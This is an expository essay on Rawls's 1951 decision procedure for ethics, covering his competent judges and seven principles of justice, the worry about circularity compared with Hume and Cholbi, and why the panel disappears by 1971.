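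In a foundationalist theory of justification, some beliefs form a base that supports the rest, while in a coherentist theory beliefs support one another. Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila regard the 1951 method as mainly foundationalist, with considered judgments as the base, and treat the correction of judgments by principles as a minor coherentist element. That seems right for 1951, when Rawls mentions such corrections as a way of removing "certain deviations, or confusions". The coherentist element is larger in reflective equilibrium as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, where every judgment is open to revision and a person may change judgments to fit an appealing principle.

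Scholars disagree about when Rawls arrived at the later method. *Rawls' Methodological Blueprint* (2015) cites two who find it as early as 1946, because Rawls was already looking for an explication of people's convictions that would be stable over time and could settle real disputes. Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila date it to 1955, when he started from conflicting views and revised both. The 1951 test of correction falls between these dates. It already allows principles to overrule judgments, but Rawls speaks of principles prevailing only against a subclass of the considered judgments, and the rest still serve as the evidence.

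### The seven principles of justice

Rawls offers seven principles, shortened below, as an explication of judgments about the justice of actions. They apply when two people's claims would foreseeably conflict if both were satisfied. The claims may be for things such as food, for activities such as the pursuit of knowledge, or for what he calls enabling goods, which help people produce or use other goods.

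1. Judge all the conflicting claims by the same principles.
2. Presume that every claim deserves satisfaction. The only acceptable reason for refusing or limiting one is that satisfying it would foreseeably interfere with another claim.
3. Don't refuse or limit a claim for the sake of another unless there is evidence that it will interfere directly and substantially. The worthier the claim, the more interference others should tolerate.
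4. Satisfy as many claims as the other principles allow, and look for a way to secure both interests before sacrificing either.
5. Use only means that demonstrably serve the interest in question. If the means affect other people's interests, weigh those too.
6. Rank claims by their strength, which is proportional to how far the claimant has the need, want or liking that the good satisfies.
7. Satisfy equal claims equally if possible, and otherwise choose between them by an impartial method such as drawing the highest card. Satisfy unequal claims in order of strength.

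Rawls compares the first principle to equality before the law. The principle is purely formal, since a nobleman could comply with it by ranking every claim, including his own, according to the claimant's birth. The principle about strength rules this out, because birth is not a need, want or liking that food or clothing satisfies. Rawls presents the principle about interference as a generalisation of the "clear and present danger" rule, which American courts used to decide when the state may restrict speech.

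Rawls defines a state of affairs as just if it secures the same interests it would have secured had everyone who helped bring it about applied the principles intelligently, so nobody can judge a distribution without knowing its history. Two villages may divide their land identically today, one because the families drew lots for equal claims and the other because a landlord drove some families out.

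Alican argues that Rawls's own procedure doesn't justify these principles. The procedure requires agreement among nearly all competent judges, and Alican thinks many such judges would reject what he sees as a liberal conception of justice. The ancient Greeks, for instance, accepted moral principles that allowed and even required class distinctions. Rawls can't exclude a judge in the Athens of Pericles for approving of such principles, since he doesn't define competence by the verdicts a judge reaches. Alican concludes that Rawls is dogmatic in supporting his own principles.

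Alican is right that Rawls has not shown the agreement his procedure requires. But the charge of dogmatism seems too strong for the 1951 paper, where Rawls introduces the listed principles as "what are hoped to be satisfactory principles" and says they must face the four tests. Alican also hasn't shown that judges would disagree. An Athenian who favoured class distinctions may never have appraised a slave's interests as carefully as his own, in which case he lacked one of the marks of competence. Alican replies that this can explain away some disagreements but surely not all, and he is probably right on that general point.

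### The Inquisition and freedom of belief

Rawls illustrates the principles with the Inquisition, through which the Catholic Church prosecuted heretics. Its defenders held that heretical teaching increased the number of the damned and so interfered with other people's interest in salvation. If that had been true, the interference would have been as serious as any could be. Rawls objects that no evidence acceptable by the standards of inductive logic supports the belief. His principle about interference requires such evidence, so the proceedings were unjust.

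He then considers the opposite kind of intolerance, in which an institution forbids people to believe anything without good evidence and represses those who do. Rawls considers this unjust too, because a claim deserves satisfaction unless it interferes with another, and a belief without evidence doesn't necessarily affect anyone else. He points out that nobody accuses a scientist of injustice for believing a hypothesis while she is still looking for evidence. Nor does anyone, religious or not, say that holding a religious faith is unjust, though some think it mistaken.

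Rawls draws from the two cases a rule of justice that he thinks people already accept. People may believe whatever they see fit, "but not at the peril of another". When an action affects other people's interests, the beliefs behind it must be established beyond reasonable doubt. This requirement looks stricter than the principle it comes from, which refers only to a reasonable expectation. A health officer who closes a well because it is probably poisoned has a reasonable expectation of harm, but she can't prove beyond reasonable doubt that the water is poisonous. Perhaps Rawls would say she only needs to establish the risk.

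Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila object that Rawls's illustration doesn't follow the method he has just described. He starts with finished principles and shows that they agree with general convictions about free thought and the Inquisition, rather than collecting verdicts and drawing principles from them. They find the same pattern in his dissertation, where he appeals to principles of practical reason, common sense and the New Testament to defend a principle about people who contemplate evil without doing it. In their view, both works resemble the hypothetico-deductive model, in which a scientist proposes a hypothesis, works out its consequences and checks them. They conclude that Rawls's main argument for the method fails, because he hasn't shown it producing principles that can guide decisions.

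The objection is stronger on the point about evidence. Rawls's examples of the scientist and the believer are general types, and neither involves two people with conflicting claims, so by his own conditions they aren't considered judgments. He has shown that the principles lead to a widely accepted result about freedom of belief, which is some support but falls well short of a case-by-case match. Starting from finished principles is a smaller fault, and Rawls has an answer to it.

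### Nine units of food

To illustrate the tests, suppose nine units of food are available for three people. Ada needs six units, and Ben and Cara need three each, so the food is three units short. In this example, the strength of a person's claim is the number of units they need.

Ada then has the strongest claim and receives her six units first. Ben and Cara have equal claims to the remaining three units and get one and a half each. The other principles override Rawls's fourth, which might seem to favour giving each person three units, since that would fully satisfy two of them. Now suppose that competent judges, without consulting any principle, would give everyone three quarters of what they need.

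| Claimant | Units needed | Share under principles 6 and 7 | Share the judges would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Ben | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Cara | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The shares differ, so P(c) ≠ J(c) and the explication fails the test of fit on this case. Its defender could exclude food shortages from the range, but that would make the explication less comprehensive and leave out a kind of dispute that principles of justice ought to cover.

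The failure depends on how one measures the strength of a claim. Rawls says that someone should devise a test of the need for food, but he doesn't supply one. If strength meant the fraction of a person's need that is still unmet, all three would have equal claims, because nobody has eaten yet. Satisfying those claims equally could then mean meeting three quarters of each person's need, as the judges chose, or giving each person three units. The principles have to be more definite before anyone can say whether they fit the judges' decision.

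Under the original reading, the judges would next discuss the principles. Someone might point out that if Ada needs nine units and the others need eight each, Ada would get everything and the others nothing, although their needs are nearly as great. If the judges still found this unacceptable after a free discussion, the principles would be failing the test of acceptance. If somebody persuaded them that the greatest need should always come first, the principles might still pass.

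The judges agree about the original case, so it can't test the principles on hard cases. A harder case replaces the food with nine doses of a medicine that works only if a patient takes the full course. Ada gets six doses, and a draw decides whether Ben or Cara gets the other three. Some judges might have wanted all three patients in a draw, since needing more doses doesn't make a person more ill. The principles would pass this test if nearly all the judges, including those who disagreed at first, came to find the result reasonable.

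Finally, the judges would compare their original verdict about the food with the principles and ask which seems mistaken. They may have suspected Ada of exaggerating, and now learn that she does need six units to stay alive, while Ben and Cara can manage on less for a while. They might then decide that she should have had her six, in which case their verdict rested on a false belief and the principles have held up against it. If they learn nothing new and still prefer equal proportions, the principles have failed this test too and need revising.

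Revising a principle to fit one case can make it fail in another. Sharing in proportion to need would fit the judges' verdict here, but it might not fit a case in which one family is starving and the judges think it should eat before anyone else gets a share. Whoever changes a principle therefore has to recheck the cases that the old version handled correctly.

### Justification in reverse

Rawls recognises that the order in which he presents the procedure could make it look like a recipe for discovering principles. He answers that finding a successful explication will take ingenuity, and repeats that the steps are best read as a justification in reverse.

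Suppose a magistrate releases a preacher whose neighbours accuse him of endangering their souls. To justify the release, she first shows that it follows from the principles, since nobody has produced evidence that the preaching interferes with anyone's interests. If the neighbours ask why they should accept the principles, she has to show that the principles pass the four tests. She needs to discuss competent judges and the conditions under which they judged only if the neighbours are still unsatisfied.

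Criticism of a decision follows the same order. To show that a decision is unjust, Rawls says, one shows that a competent person using the principles would have decided differently. Each principle the decision violates is a further reason against it, and together these reasons can be decisive.

Rawls's answer to the complaint that he begins with finished principles is that nobody has to explain how they were thought of. A lucky guess is as good as a generalisation from hundreds of verdicts if it passes the tests. The magistrate still needs the verdicts to show that the principles fit them, and Rawls had not collected any in 1951.

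## Does choosing judges by their traits avoid circular reasoning?

Finding principles that fit thousands of considered judgments would prove nothing if those principles had already been used to choose the judges, or if the judges had used them to reach their verdicts. Rawls recognized both problems and guarded against them.

### The circles Rawls blocks

Suppose a philosopher wants to support the principle that the eldest claimant should always come first. She defines a competent judge as someone who accepts this principle, finds thirty such people, and reports that they all prefer the eldest. Her rival, who thinks the youngest should come first, does the same with thirty other people. Both get perfect agreement, but they learn nothing from it because their definitions guaranteed the result.

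If competent judges seem to apply certain principles intuitively, Rawls wants to count that as a reason for accepting the principles. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, he points out that this reasoning would be circular if people counted as competent because they applied those principles, so he defines competence by traits alone.

Alican concludes that one should take a case to the judges, not select the judges by how they would decide it. His example is the sale of a daughter into marriage. He means that anyone who follows Rawls's procedure has to leave it to the judges to reject the practice, and can't exclude its defenders beforehand for defending it. He doesn't claim that the practice is just.

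Rawls says we can't define competence by principles "at least at the beginning of our inquiry". This seems to leave room for doing so later. Once some principles had passed all the tests, a college for magistrates could reasonably call a student competent when she applied them well. But her verdicts could no longer serve as evidence for the principles.

The other circle concerns how judges reach their verdicts. Judges chosen for their traits might all work out their verdicts from the same book of moral philosophy. Those verdicts would then fit the book's principles even if the principles were bad. This is why Rawls requires a considered judgment to be intuitive, and why Desmond's calculation about happiness didn't count in the dispute over the piano.

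This safeguard covers only what a judge can detect by introspection. A nurse who learnt twenty years ago to treat the most urgent patient first may no longer think of the rule. Her verdicts then count as intuitive, and they support the rule she was taught.

Rawls also lets a judge apply a common-sense rule, such as that people should keep promises. As he defines them, such rules only record what principles imply, so a judge who follows the rule about promises necessarily reaches a verdict that fits the principle behind it. Rawls excludes principles that a judge applies deliberately, but not ones she has absorbed. It is hard to see how he could avoid this, since everyone learns moral habits from other people.

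### How much morality the marks contain

Some of Rawls's requirements already sound moral. He requires that judges be "reasonable", that everyone have a "fair opportunity" to speak, and that judges appraise each interest with equal care. If these are moral notions, he may have built some of his conclusions into the choice of judges.

"Reasonable" is the least worrying of these terms. In everyday speech it can mean willing to compromise, which is moral praise, but Rawls's tests for it concern evidence, reasons, open-mindedness and awareness of one's own bias. A rather selfish person could pass them all. The condition that people have a "fair opportunity" to speak is more doubtful. Rawls justifies it by the need to know the facts, but if that were the only reason, a judge could skip a hearing whenever she already knew what someone would say. If she still owes that person a hearing, the reason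 is moral.

The requirement of sympathetic knowledge comes closest to Rawls's conclusions. A judge has to work out what each interest means to the people who have it, and one of Rawls's seven principles ranks claims by how far each claimant has the relevant need, want or liking. A judge who has imagined how badly each person wants something will probably lean towards the person who wants it most, so a verdict that fits that principle supports it less than it seems to. Similarly, she has to appraise every interest with the same care, and Rawls's first principle requires judging every claim by the same principles.

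Still, the panel can include people whose morality is not impartial. A judge who thinks parents should put their own children first can vividly imagine a stranger's hunger and yet approve of a father who feeds his son first. Rawls does make a moral assumption when he excludes people who won't even consider a servant's interests, but it is a modest one that leaves many questions open, including whether to satisfy the strongest claim or the greatest number of claims.

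Rawls's demand for evidence causes a less obvious difficulty, because it appears both among the marks of competence and in his case against the Inquisition. If he applies the demand strictly, inquisitors aren't competent judges, so their verdicts can't count against his principle. But the strict reading would also exclude many peaceful believers, who hold articles of faith without such evidence, as Rawls acknowledges. If he asks only for good sense about evidence in ordinary matters, some inquisitors might qualify. Competent judges from different centuries would then disagree about punishing heretics, and by the stability condition there would be no considered judgment on the question either way.

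Rawls could correctly reply that he chose the demand for evidence because it helps people to know things, not because of whom it would exclude. He therefore did not choose judges by their verdicts, but the way he chose them still provides part of the support for the principle about interference.

### Checking the marks without an answer key

An optician can test a patient's eyesight because she knows which letters are on the chart. To show in the same way that people with the traits Rawls lists tend to judge moral questions correctly, we would need a set of cases whose right answers someone already knew.

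Moral questions that nobody seriously disputes, such as whether it is wrong to torture a child for amusement, can't show that Rawls's judges do better than ignorant and closed-minded people, who also answer them correctly. Disputed questions might reveal a difference, but there are no agreed answers to check the judges against.

We can sometimes tell that a judge is unreliable without knowing the right answers ourselves. For example, we know that a blindfolded football referee will make mistakes, even if we don't know what the correct decisions are. Similarly, a judge who believes a nearly dry well is full is a poor guide to who should draw from it, almost whatever justice requires. This is the best defence of Rawls's marks, and it works well for factual knowledge and respect for evidence.

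Choosing judges by their traits avoids circular reasoning less well when the trait is impartiality. Rawls calls fear and partiality "recognized obstructions in the determination of justice". Someone who thinks loyalty to kin is part of justice won't recognise partiality as an obstruction. No measurement could prove him wrong, so Rawls would have to persuade him by moral argument.

Rawls's general answer is to compare ethics with inductive logic. This depends on assuming that "men have a capacity for knowing right and wrong". Inductive logic needs a similar assumption about true and false, so he could say that ethics is no worse off. Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila think that the only major change he needed to make to apply the inductive method to ethics was to use the judgments of reasonable people as data instead of scientists' observations.

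The comparison with induction holds for defending moral judgment as a whole, since people may have to rely on some moral judgments to do so, as they rely on induction to defend induction. It fails for the choice of judges. Suppose two weather forecasters each announce a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on seventy-one of the first forecaster's days and forty of the second's. Anyone who accepts induction can now tell which forecaster to trust. In ethics, one can accept that people have some capacity for knowing right and wrong and still not know which people have more of it, because there is no observable outcome, like the rain, to check their judgments against.

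Rawls hopes that success in finding principles will confirm the capacity he has assumed. This is not circular, since scientists often assume something provisionally and then see whether the results support it. But the results he has in mind are principles that fit the judges' verdicts, gain acceptance and settle hard cases, and a practice could achieve all of these without anybody knowing an independent truth. For example, well-brought-up people might agree about whom to serve first at dinner. Someone could write rules that fit their verdicts, the others could accept the rules after discussion, and the rules could even settle what to do when a bishop and an ambassador arrive together. Few people would conclude that the diners had discovered an independent truth about who should be served first.

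### Hume's true judges

Hume faced a similar difficulty about art two centuries earlier, in *Of the Standard of Taste*. The comparison with ethics is natural because he drew partly on Francis Hutcheson's proposal that emotions are the foundation of moral judgment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* explains. Hume held that beauty exists in the mind and not in objects, but he also thought it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton. He proposed trusting critics with five qualities: strong sense, delicate sentiment, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He took the joint verdict of such "true judges" to be the standard of taste. He then asked how anyone could tell them from pretenders, and answered that this was a question of fact that people would have to argue about like any other.

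Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, quotes the philosopher Peter Kivy's statement of the apparent circle: good works are the ones that good critics approve, good critics are the ones with the five qualities, and critics with the five qualities are the ones who approve good works.

Rawls is in less danger of this circle than Hume, for whom the judges' joint verdict is the standard. Rawls treats his judges' verdicts as evidence, calling them only the "most likely repository" of people's sense of right and wrong, so he needs some reason to think the judges reliable. Hume would not need one if the judges' agreement simply made a work good.

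Kivy tried to break Hume's circle by taking the qualities one at a time. People show good sense and freedom from prejudice outside art, so one can identify these qualities without knowing which paintings are good. Delicacy is the ability to notice small features that make a work better or worse. Kivy thought that people with a general emotional sensitivity, which Hume calls delicacy of passion, would probably have this too. Only practice and comparison would then depend on knowing which art is good. Windsor disagrees about delicacy. Hume recommended cultivating taste as compensation for the sorrows that come with strong passions, which suggests that sensitive people don't have good taste unless they work at it.

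Sympathetic knowledge, another trait Rawls requires of judges, raises a similar doubt. We can check whether a person understands what a night worker goes through by asking night workers, without first settling any moral question. But this check doesn't show that people who understand others well also decide disputes correctly.

Windsor's own answer to the circularity problem uses a story Hume took from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine and call it good, except that one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Bystanders laugh at them, but when somebody empties the barrel, there is an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Windsor thinks Hume needs something in art that can confirm a critic's perceptions as the key confirmed the tasters', and finds it in the test of time. Some works, such as Homer's poems, have pleased people in many countries for many centuries.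 One can draw rules from these works about which features please and which don't, then test whether a critic notices the same features when they are faint or mixed with others. The argument isn't circular if the works have lasted because people in general enjoyed them, rather than because true judges approved them.

Rawls requires agreement among judges at other times and places, which resembles a test of time. But he counts only the agreement of competent judges, so it can't provide independent evidence that the marks of competence are the right ones. Counting everybody wouldn't help him either, because large numbers of people approved of slavery for thousands of years. That approval lasted partly because slaves had little say, whereas Homer's lasting popularity doesn't depend on silencing anyone. Even in art the test can mislead for a long time. Windsor mentions that Caravaggio fell out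 of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and that critics didn't rediscover him until the early twentieth.

Kivy also accused Hume of an infinite regress, because to say that a critic has "good sense" is both to describe him and to praise him. To know that someone has *good* sense, one must already be able to tell good from bad. Windsor replies that one can measure good sense and freedom from prejudice against facts, but accepts that this leaves open the deeper question of why these are the right qualities for a critic. Hume's answer was that everyone values them. Windsor isn't wholly convinced, and cites Víctor Durà-Vilà's argument that a critic sometimes also needs courage to champion a work against prevailing prejudice.

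Rawls also leaves out courage. His judges may need it even though he protects them from punishment, because a judge who condemns something that everyone around her accepts may fear ridicule or being wrong. If she speaks up anyway, the stability condition will probably discard her verdict, because the other competent judges don't share it.

### The credentials problem

In 2007 the philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that a similar difficulty prevents people from identifying moral experts, even if such experts exist. Only non-experts need the advice, and they don't know enough to tell whether the advice they get in a complicated situation is correct, so they can't tell whether the adviser is an expert. Cholbi calls this the credentials problem. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can ask how many of a surgeon's patients survived, but no such figure exists for moral advisers.

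Cholbi also thinks that giving correct advice with good reasons isn't enough to make someone a moral expert. Such a person might not care about her own advice, and he thinks a real expert would be moved by it. This requirement doesn't help anyone find an expert, because although one can often see whether an adviser follows her own advice, fanatics follow theirs too.

Rawls can't choose his judges for accepting the correct moral theory, because he would need to know the theory first, and their agreement with it would be no evidence for it. This rules out selecting them by the knowledge that Cholbi (2018) requires of moral experts. *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* argues that moral expertise consists at least partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory, and that experts need this knowledge to advise others.

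Harvard Medical School's *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* takes the more practical view that a clinical ethicist's competence doesn't depend on which moral theory is correct. Clinical ethicists advise on difficult decisions about patients. They agree, for example, that patients capable of deciding may refuse all treatment, and that a relative who speaks for an incapable patient should say what the patient would have wanted. Many hard cases also depend on facts, such as whether someone is in pain.

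This seems right about much of the work in hospitals, and it gives an employer something to check. An ethicist who doesn't know that a capable patient may refuse treatment should not have the job. But the agreed points are again the easy cases. Testing candidates on them can rule out a bad adviser, but it doesn't show that another will be right when the doctors and the family disagree about something no guideline covers.

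Hume suggests another reply when he remarks that many people have only a faint sense of beauty on their own, yet can enjoy a fine stroke once someone points it out. Similarly, recognising a good reason can be much easier than thinking of it. A man who would never have considered a night worker's sleep may see at once that it matters when someone mentions it. If so, non-experts can learn something about an adviser by following her reasons. Cholbi could answer that a clever speaker can make a bad reason look good, and that in a complicated case weighing the reasons is usually harder than noticing them.

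The credentials problem is less severe for Rawls than for someone who wants a moral authority to obey. His judges need no more than normal intelligence, so the person checking them may well have the required traits herself. He also submits the resulting principles to open discussion instead of asking anyone to accept them on the judges' word. Cholbi's argument depends on a gap between expert and layman, and that gap is therefore small here. But someone who shares the judges' traits may also share their mistakes.

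### Agreement and shared prejudice

When nobody can check the judges against known answers, their agreement may not show that they are right. Hume warned that some moral agreement comes merely from language. Everyone praises virtue because the word implies praise, but people can still disagree about what counts as virtuous. Homer's hero Achilles has a ferocity that Fénelon, a French writer of the late seventeenth century, would not have admired. Rawls largely avoids this problem by collecting verdicts on cases, but he still has to show that agreement on cases is a sign of correctness.

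Neither author puts numbers on this, so the figures below are an invented illustration. Suppose nine judges answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. Suppose also that they err independently, so that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. The chance that at least five of them are right is

Σ (from k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k) ≈ 0.90,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of nine. The majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, which is much better than any one judge. This result goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Unanimity looks even better. All nine are right about 4 per cent of the time (0.7^9), and all nine are wrong only about twice in 100,000 questions (0.3^9), so a unanimous verdict is almost certainly correct.

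The nine judges might also share a prejudice. In this example, it misleads all of them on 10 per cent of the questions, and they judge the rest independently as before. The table shows the results over 10,000 questions for these judges and for nine others who are right 95 per cent of the time when the prejudice doesn't mislead them.

| | Judges otherwise 70% reliable | Judges otherwise 95% reliable |
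|---|---|---|
| All nine wrong because of the prejudice | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All nine right | 363 | 5,672 |
| All nine wrong by chance | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| Proportion of unanimous verdicts that are right | 27% | 85% |

A unanimous verdict from the weaker judges is now right only about 27 per cent of the time. Nine people who are each right 70 per cent of the time are rarely all right together, but the prejudice makes them unanimous every time it operates, so it produces most of their unanimous verdicts. The stronger judges are often unanimous because they are all right, so the same prejudice produces a much smaller share of theirs.

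If the weaker judges split eight to one, the majority is right more than 99 per cent of the time, because the dissent shows that the prejudice wasn't at work. This is partly because we assume that the prejudice affects every judge. If it usually affected eight of the nine, a single dissent would be much weaker evidence that it was absent. A larger panel doesn't help. With twenty-five judges, all of them are right by their own judgment on only about one of the 10,000 questions, and they are still unanimously wrong on 1,000.

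Hume was confident that prejudices, though they may prevail for a time, "never unite in celebrating any rival to the true genius". Like Rawls's expectation that individual leanings will cancel out, this fails when everyone shares the same prejudice. Hume begins the essay by observing that people brought up under the same government may have absorbed the same prejudices early in life.

Rawls partly answers this by requiring that judges at other times and places agree, because a prejudice has to be very widespread to survive that test. If consulting judges from different societies reduced the chance of a shared prejudice from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, a unanimous verdict from the 70 per cent judges would be right about 80 per cent of the time. But Rawls doesn't say how different the times and places should be. Thirty judges from neighbouring towns with the same schools and newspapers might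 meet his requirement, although they could easily all share a prejudice.

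## Why did the panel of judges disappear by 1971?

*A Theory of Justice* has no panel of judges, so the question of how different their times and places should be does not arise. In a footnote to section 9, on the nature of moral theory, Rawls (1999) says that he follows the general point of view of his 1951 paper. The 1999 text is the revised edition, but its wording matches the passages of section 9 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from the 1971 printing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats the two works as continuous, describing the paper as an early attempt at the central question of Rawls's mature theory. Yet section 9 does not mention competent judges or explain why Rawls dropped them.

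### The two texts compared

| | 1951 | 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose judgments count | Those of people with four traits | Those of the reader and the author |
| Conditions on a judgment | Seven | Confidence, calm and nothing to gain |
| Agreement with other judges | Required | Not required |
| Hypothetical cases | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Conscious use of principles | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Revision to fit principles | A subclass of the judgments | Possibly a radical shift |
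| Form of the principles | Ordinary language | Possibly sophisticated mathematics |

Rawls writes that, for the purposes of the book, the views of the reader and the author "are the only ones that count". They use other people's opinions only to clarify their own thinking. Rawls now merely presumes competence. He assumes that everyone above a certain age who has the necessary intellectual capacity develops a sense of justice in normal social circumstances, and that a person making a considered judgment has the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. Section 9 does not mention sympathetic knowledge, the longest item on the 1951 list of traits.

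Three of the seven conditions on judgments survive in recognisable form, since Rawls still sets aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. The word "opportunity" at most implies careful inquiry into the facts. Under the 1951 rules, Ruth could not use her verdict for the night nurse until competent judges elsewhere agreed with it. Under the 1971 rules, she can use it at once, along with her view on abortion if she holds that view calmly and confidently. The later method therefore admits the disputed questions that Alican complained the panel shut out.

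Rawls says he will not ask whether one person's principles are the same as another's. He assumes they are roughly the same, or divide along a few lines that match the traditional doctrines. He still hopes for agreement, since he thinks a theory has done all one can reasonably ask if it clarifies people's thoughts and tends to reduce their disagreements. In 1951 he used agreement to help decide which judgments were evidence, and he also required the finished principles to produce it. By 1971 he no longer uses it to select the evidence, but he still wants the principles to produce it.

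In section 9, Rawls no longer has a rule against hypothetical cases, though he doesn't explicitly allow them. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats thought experiments as an important kind of argument in the later method. Rawls had become more cautious about counterexamples. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, one was enough to defeat an explication, but in 1971 he warns that a counterexample may show only that our theory is wrong somewhere, which we already know. He would rather ask how often and how far it is wrong, and which of the available theories is the best approximation.

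Rawls's rules for revising judgments are similar in 1951 and 1971. The fourth test of 1951 already let a principle overrule some judgments, though Rawls preferred to have an explanation of why they were mistaken. In 1971 he again says that people are especially likely to revise a judgment if they can explain why they went wrong. But the 1951 test applied only to a subclass of the judgments, while in 1971 a person's whole sense of justice "may or may not undergo a radical shift".

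This freedom removes the 1951 safeguard against circular testing. Rawls now checks principles against considered judgments in reflective equilibrium, which a person may already have changed to fit those principles. A good match therefore proves little by itself. The case for the principles depends much more on which rival principles the person considered before settling on them.

### Goodman and the native speaker

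Between the two texts, the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave an account of how people justify rules of inference in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He held that we justify rules and inferences together, by "making mutual adjustments between rules and accepted inferences" (quoted in Carl Knight's 2017 chapter *Reflective Equilibrium*), and that neither needs justification beyond the resulting agreement.

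Suppose someone reasons by the rule that whatever is true of every observed member of a group will be true of the next one. If the first six passengers on a bus were all born on a Tuesday, the rule implies that the seventh probably was too. Hardly anyone would accept that inference, so the rule needs restricting. But a gambler who has seen five reds in a row may feel sure that black is due, which conflicts with the rule that one spin of a fair wheel does not affect the next. In this case he should give up the inference rather than the rule.

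Rawls had compared ethics with induction four years before Goodman's book came out, and had already let principles correct judgments in both. So the claim philosophers sometimes make, that he took his method from Goodman and applied it to ethics, can be only partly right. Goodman's account is more even-handed than Rawls's because it treats neither the rules nor the inferences as final, and it needs no class of competent reasoners.

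In 1971 Rawls also introduces a comparison with grammar, citing the linguist Noam Chomsky. Native speakers of English say "a big red bus" and notice something odd about "a red big bus", though few of them could state the rule. A linguist looks for rules that sort sentences as the speaker does. Similarly, a theory of justice, at least to begin with, describes a person's sense of justice. Its principles should lead to both the person's judgments and the reasons supporting them, which Rawls did not include in a considered judgment in 1951.

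This comparison makes a panel largely unnecessary. Nearly everyone is competent in their own language, so a linguist can start with one speaker and doesn't have to look for unusually fair-minded ones. The rules of grammar may be far more complicated than anything the speaker could state. Rawls expects the same of justice, and thinks an adequate account may eventually need fairly sophisticated mathematics.

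The comparison does not hold for revision. Knight's chapter, following the philosopher Norman Daniels, points out that people generally cannot replace their judgments about grammar as they can their moral judgments. If a linguist's rule forbids "a big red bus", the rule is wrong, and English speakers have no reason to change how they talk. Rawls partly allows for this by stressing that description is only the provisional aim of moral theory. R. M. Hare later attacked the comparison more fundamentally.

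### Narrow and wide reflective equilibrium

Rawls describes two ways judgments and principles can come into agreement. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person considers only principles that more or less match her existing judgments and resolves small discrepancies. In wide reflective equilibrium, she considers every principle to which she might plausibly conform her judgments, along with all the relevant philosophical arguments.

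Suppose Ruth thinks the nurse's sleep should come before the piano and a hungry family should eat first, but she once gave the best parking space to the tenant who had lived in the building longest. She notices that "the greatest need comes first" fits all of these judgments except the one about the parking space, and decides she was wrong about that. She has reached a narrow equilibrium. To reach a wide one, she would also have to consider other principles, such as producing the most happiness overall or rewarding people for what they have contributed. She might end up abandoning the principle of need.

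Rawls says that moral philosophy is concerned with the second kind, though he doubts that anyone can reach it. Nobody can examine every possible principle, and he isn't sure that the idea of all relevant arguments is well defined. He compares his own principles with a few familiar rivals, such as utilitarianism, and claims only to have moved closer to the ideal. He also leaves open whether an equilibrium exists, whether there is only one, and whether the result depends on the judgments a person starts with.

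*The Independence of Moral Theory*, a lecture that Rawls gave in 1974 and published in 1975, argues that philosophers can study moral conceptions without first settling questions about meaning and knowledge. In a remark that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, Rawls says there that people have considered judgments at every level of generality. This means that a person's confidence in a general standard can count against her verdict on a case.

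Daniels developed the wide version in a 1979 article. He distinguishes considered judgments, principles, and background theories, including theories of what a person is and what morality does in a society. He wants the background theories to support the principles on grounds somewhat independent of how well the principles match the considered judgments. Rawls's title refers to a different kind of independence, that of one branch of philosophy from others.

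In simple notation, let A be the set of judgments that support the principles and B the set that support the background theories. If B contains only judgments that are already in A, the background theories add nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia states the constraint strictly, so that no judgment may belong to both sets:

A ∩ B = ∅.

Its example is a man who is convinced that no one should be very badly off. He adopts a principle that says so, then offers two further theories to support it. One is that nobody should be badly off except through their own genuine choice, and the other is that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together they support his principle. But if his only reason for denying responsibility is his original conviction, he has counted that conviction twice.

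Daniels compares the benefit of independent support to how scientists tell a law from an accidental generalisation. Every coin in a certain jar may be silver, but no wider theory explains why, so nobody expects the next coin to be silver. Similarly, a principle might fit a person's judgments by luck, and independent theories could reveal this. The philosopher Michael DePaul replies that considering enough cases could reveal it too. D. W. Haslett objects that the constraint encourages people to hold judgments back to use later in support of the background theories. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, answers that a judgment which supports the principles counts towards them from the start and can't be used again.

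Independent background theories give a single person some of the outside checking that other judges provided in 1951, but the check is weaker because all the judgments in A and B still belong to one person. A man who grew up believing that servants feel less than their masters could keep the two sets separate and still have acquired both from the same upbringing.

### Possible reasons for dropping the panel

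Rawls comes nearest to an explanation when he says that philosophers lack a good account of the structure of even one person's conception of justice. If they could characterise one educated person's sense of justice, he thinks, they might have a good beginning. He adds that we may suppose that everyone has within themselves the whole form of a moral conception. This is a reason to start with one person, and perhaps to leave the panel until later, but not an argument that the panel was a mistake.

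Everything beyond this is conjecture. Rawls may have found another way to secure impartiality. In 1971 he asks which principles people would choose in the "original position", an imagined situation in which they must agree on principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. A competent judge in 1951 had to care about each interest as if it were her own, whereas people in the original position can't favour themselves because they don't know who they are.

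Rawls says he wants to reduce the direct appeal to considered judgments, partly by replacing an ethical judgment with one of "rational prudence". It is easier to ask which arrangement a person would sensibly prefer from a certain position than to balance total welfare against equality. A theorist who asks fewer moral questions needs expert moral judges less. But Rawls does not connect this with the panel, and he still uses considered judgments to check the principles chosen in the original position.

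Rawls may also have decided that the stability condition excluded too much. His book addresses economic inequality, on which careful people disagree, so a panel that had to agree would have given him few judgments to use. This explanation fits the change of subject, but nothing in section 9 confirms it.

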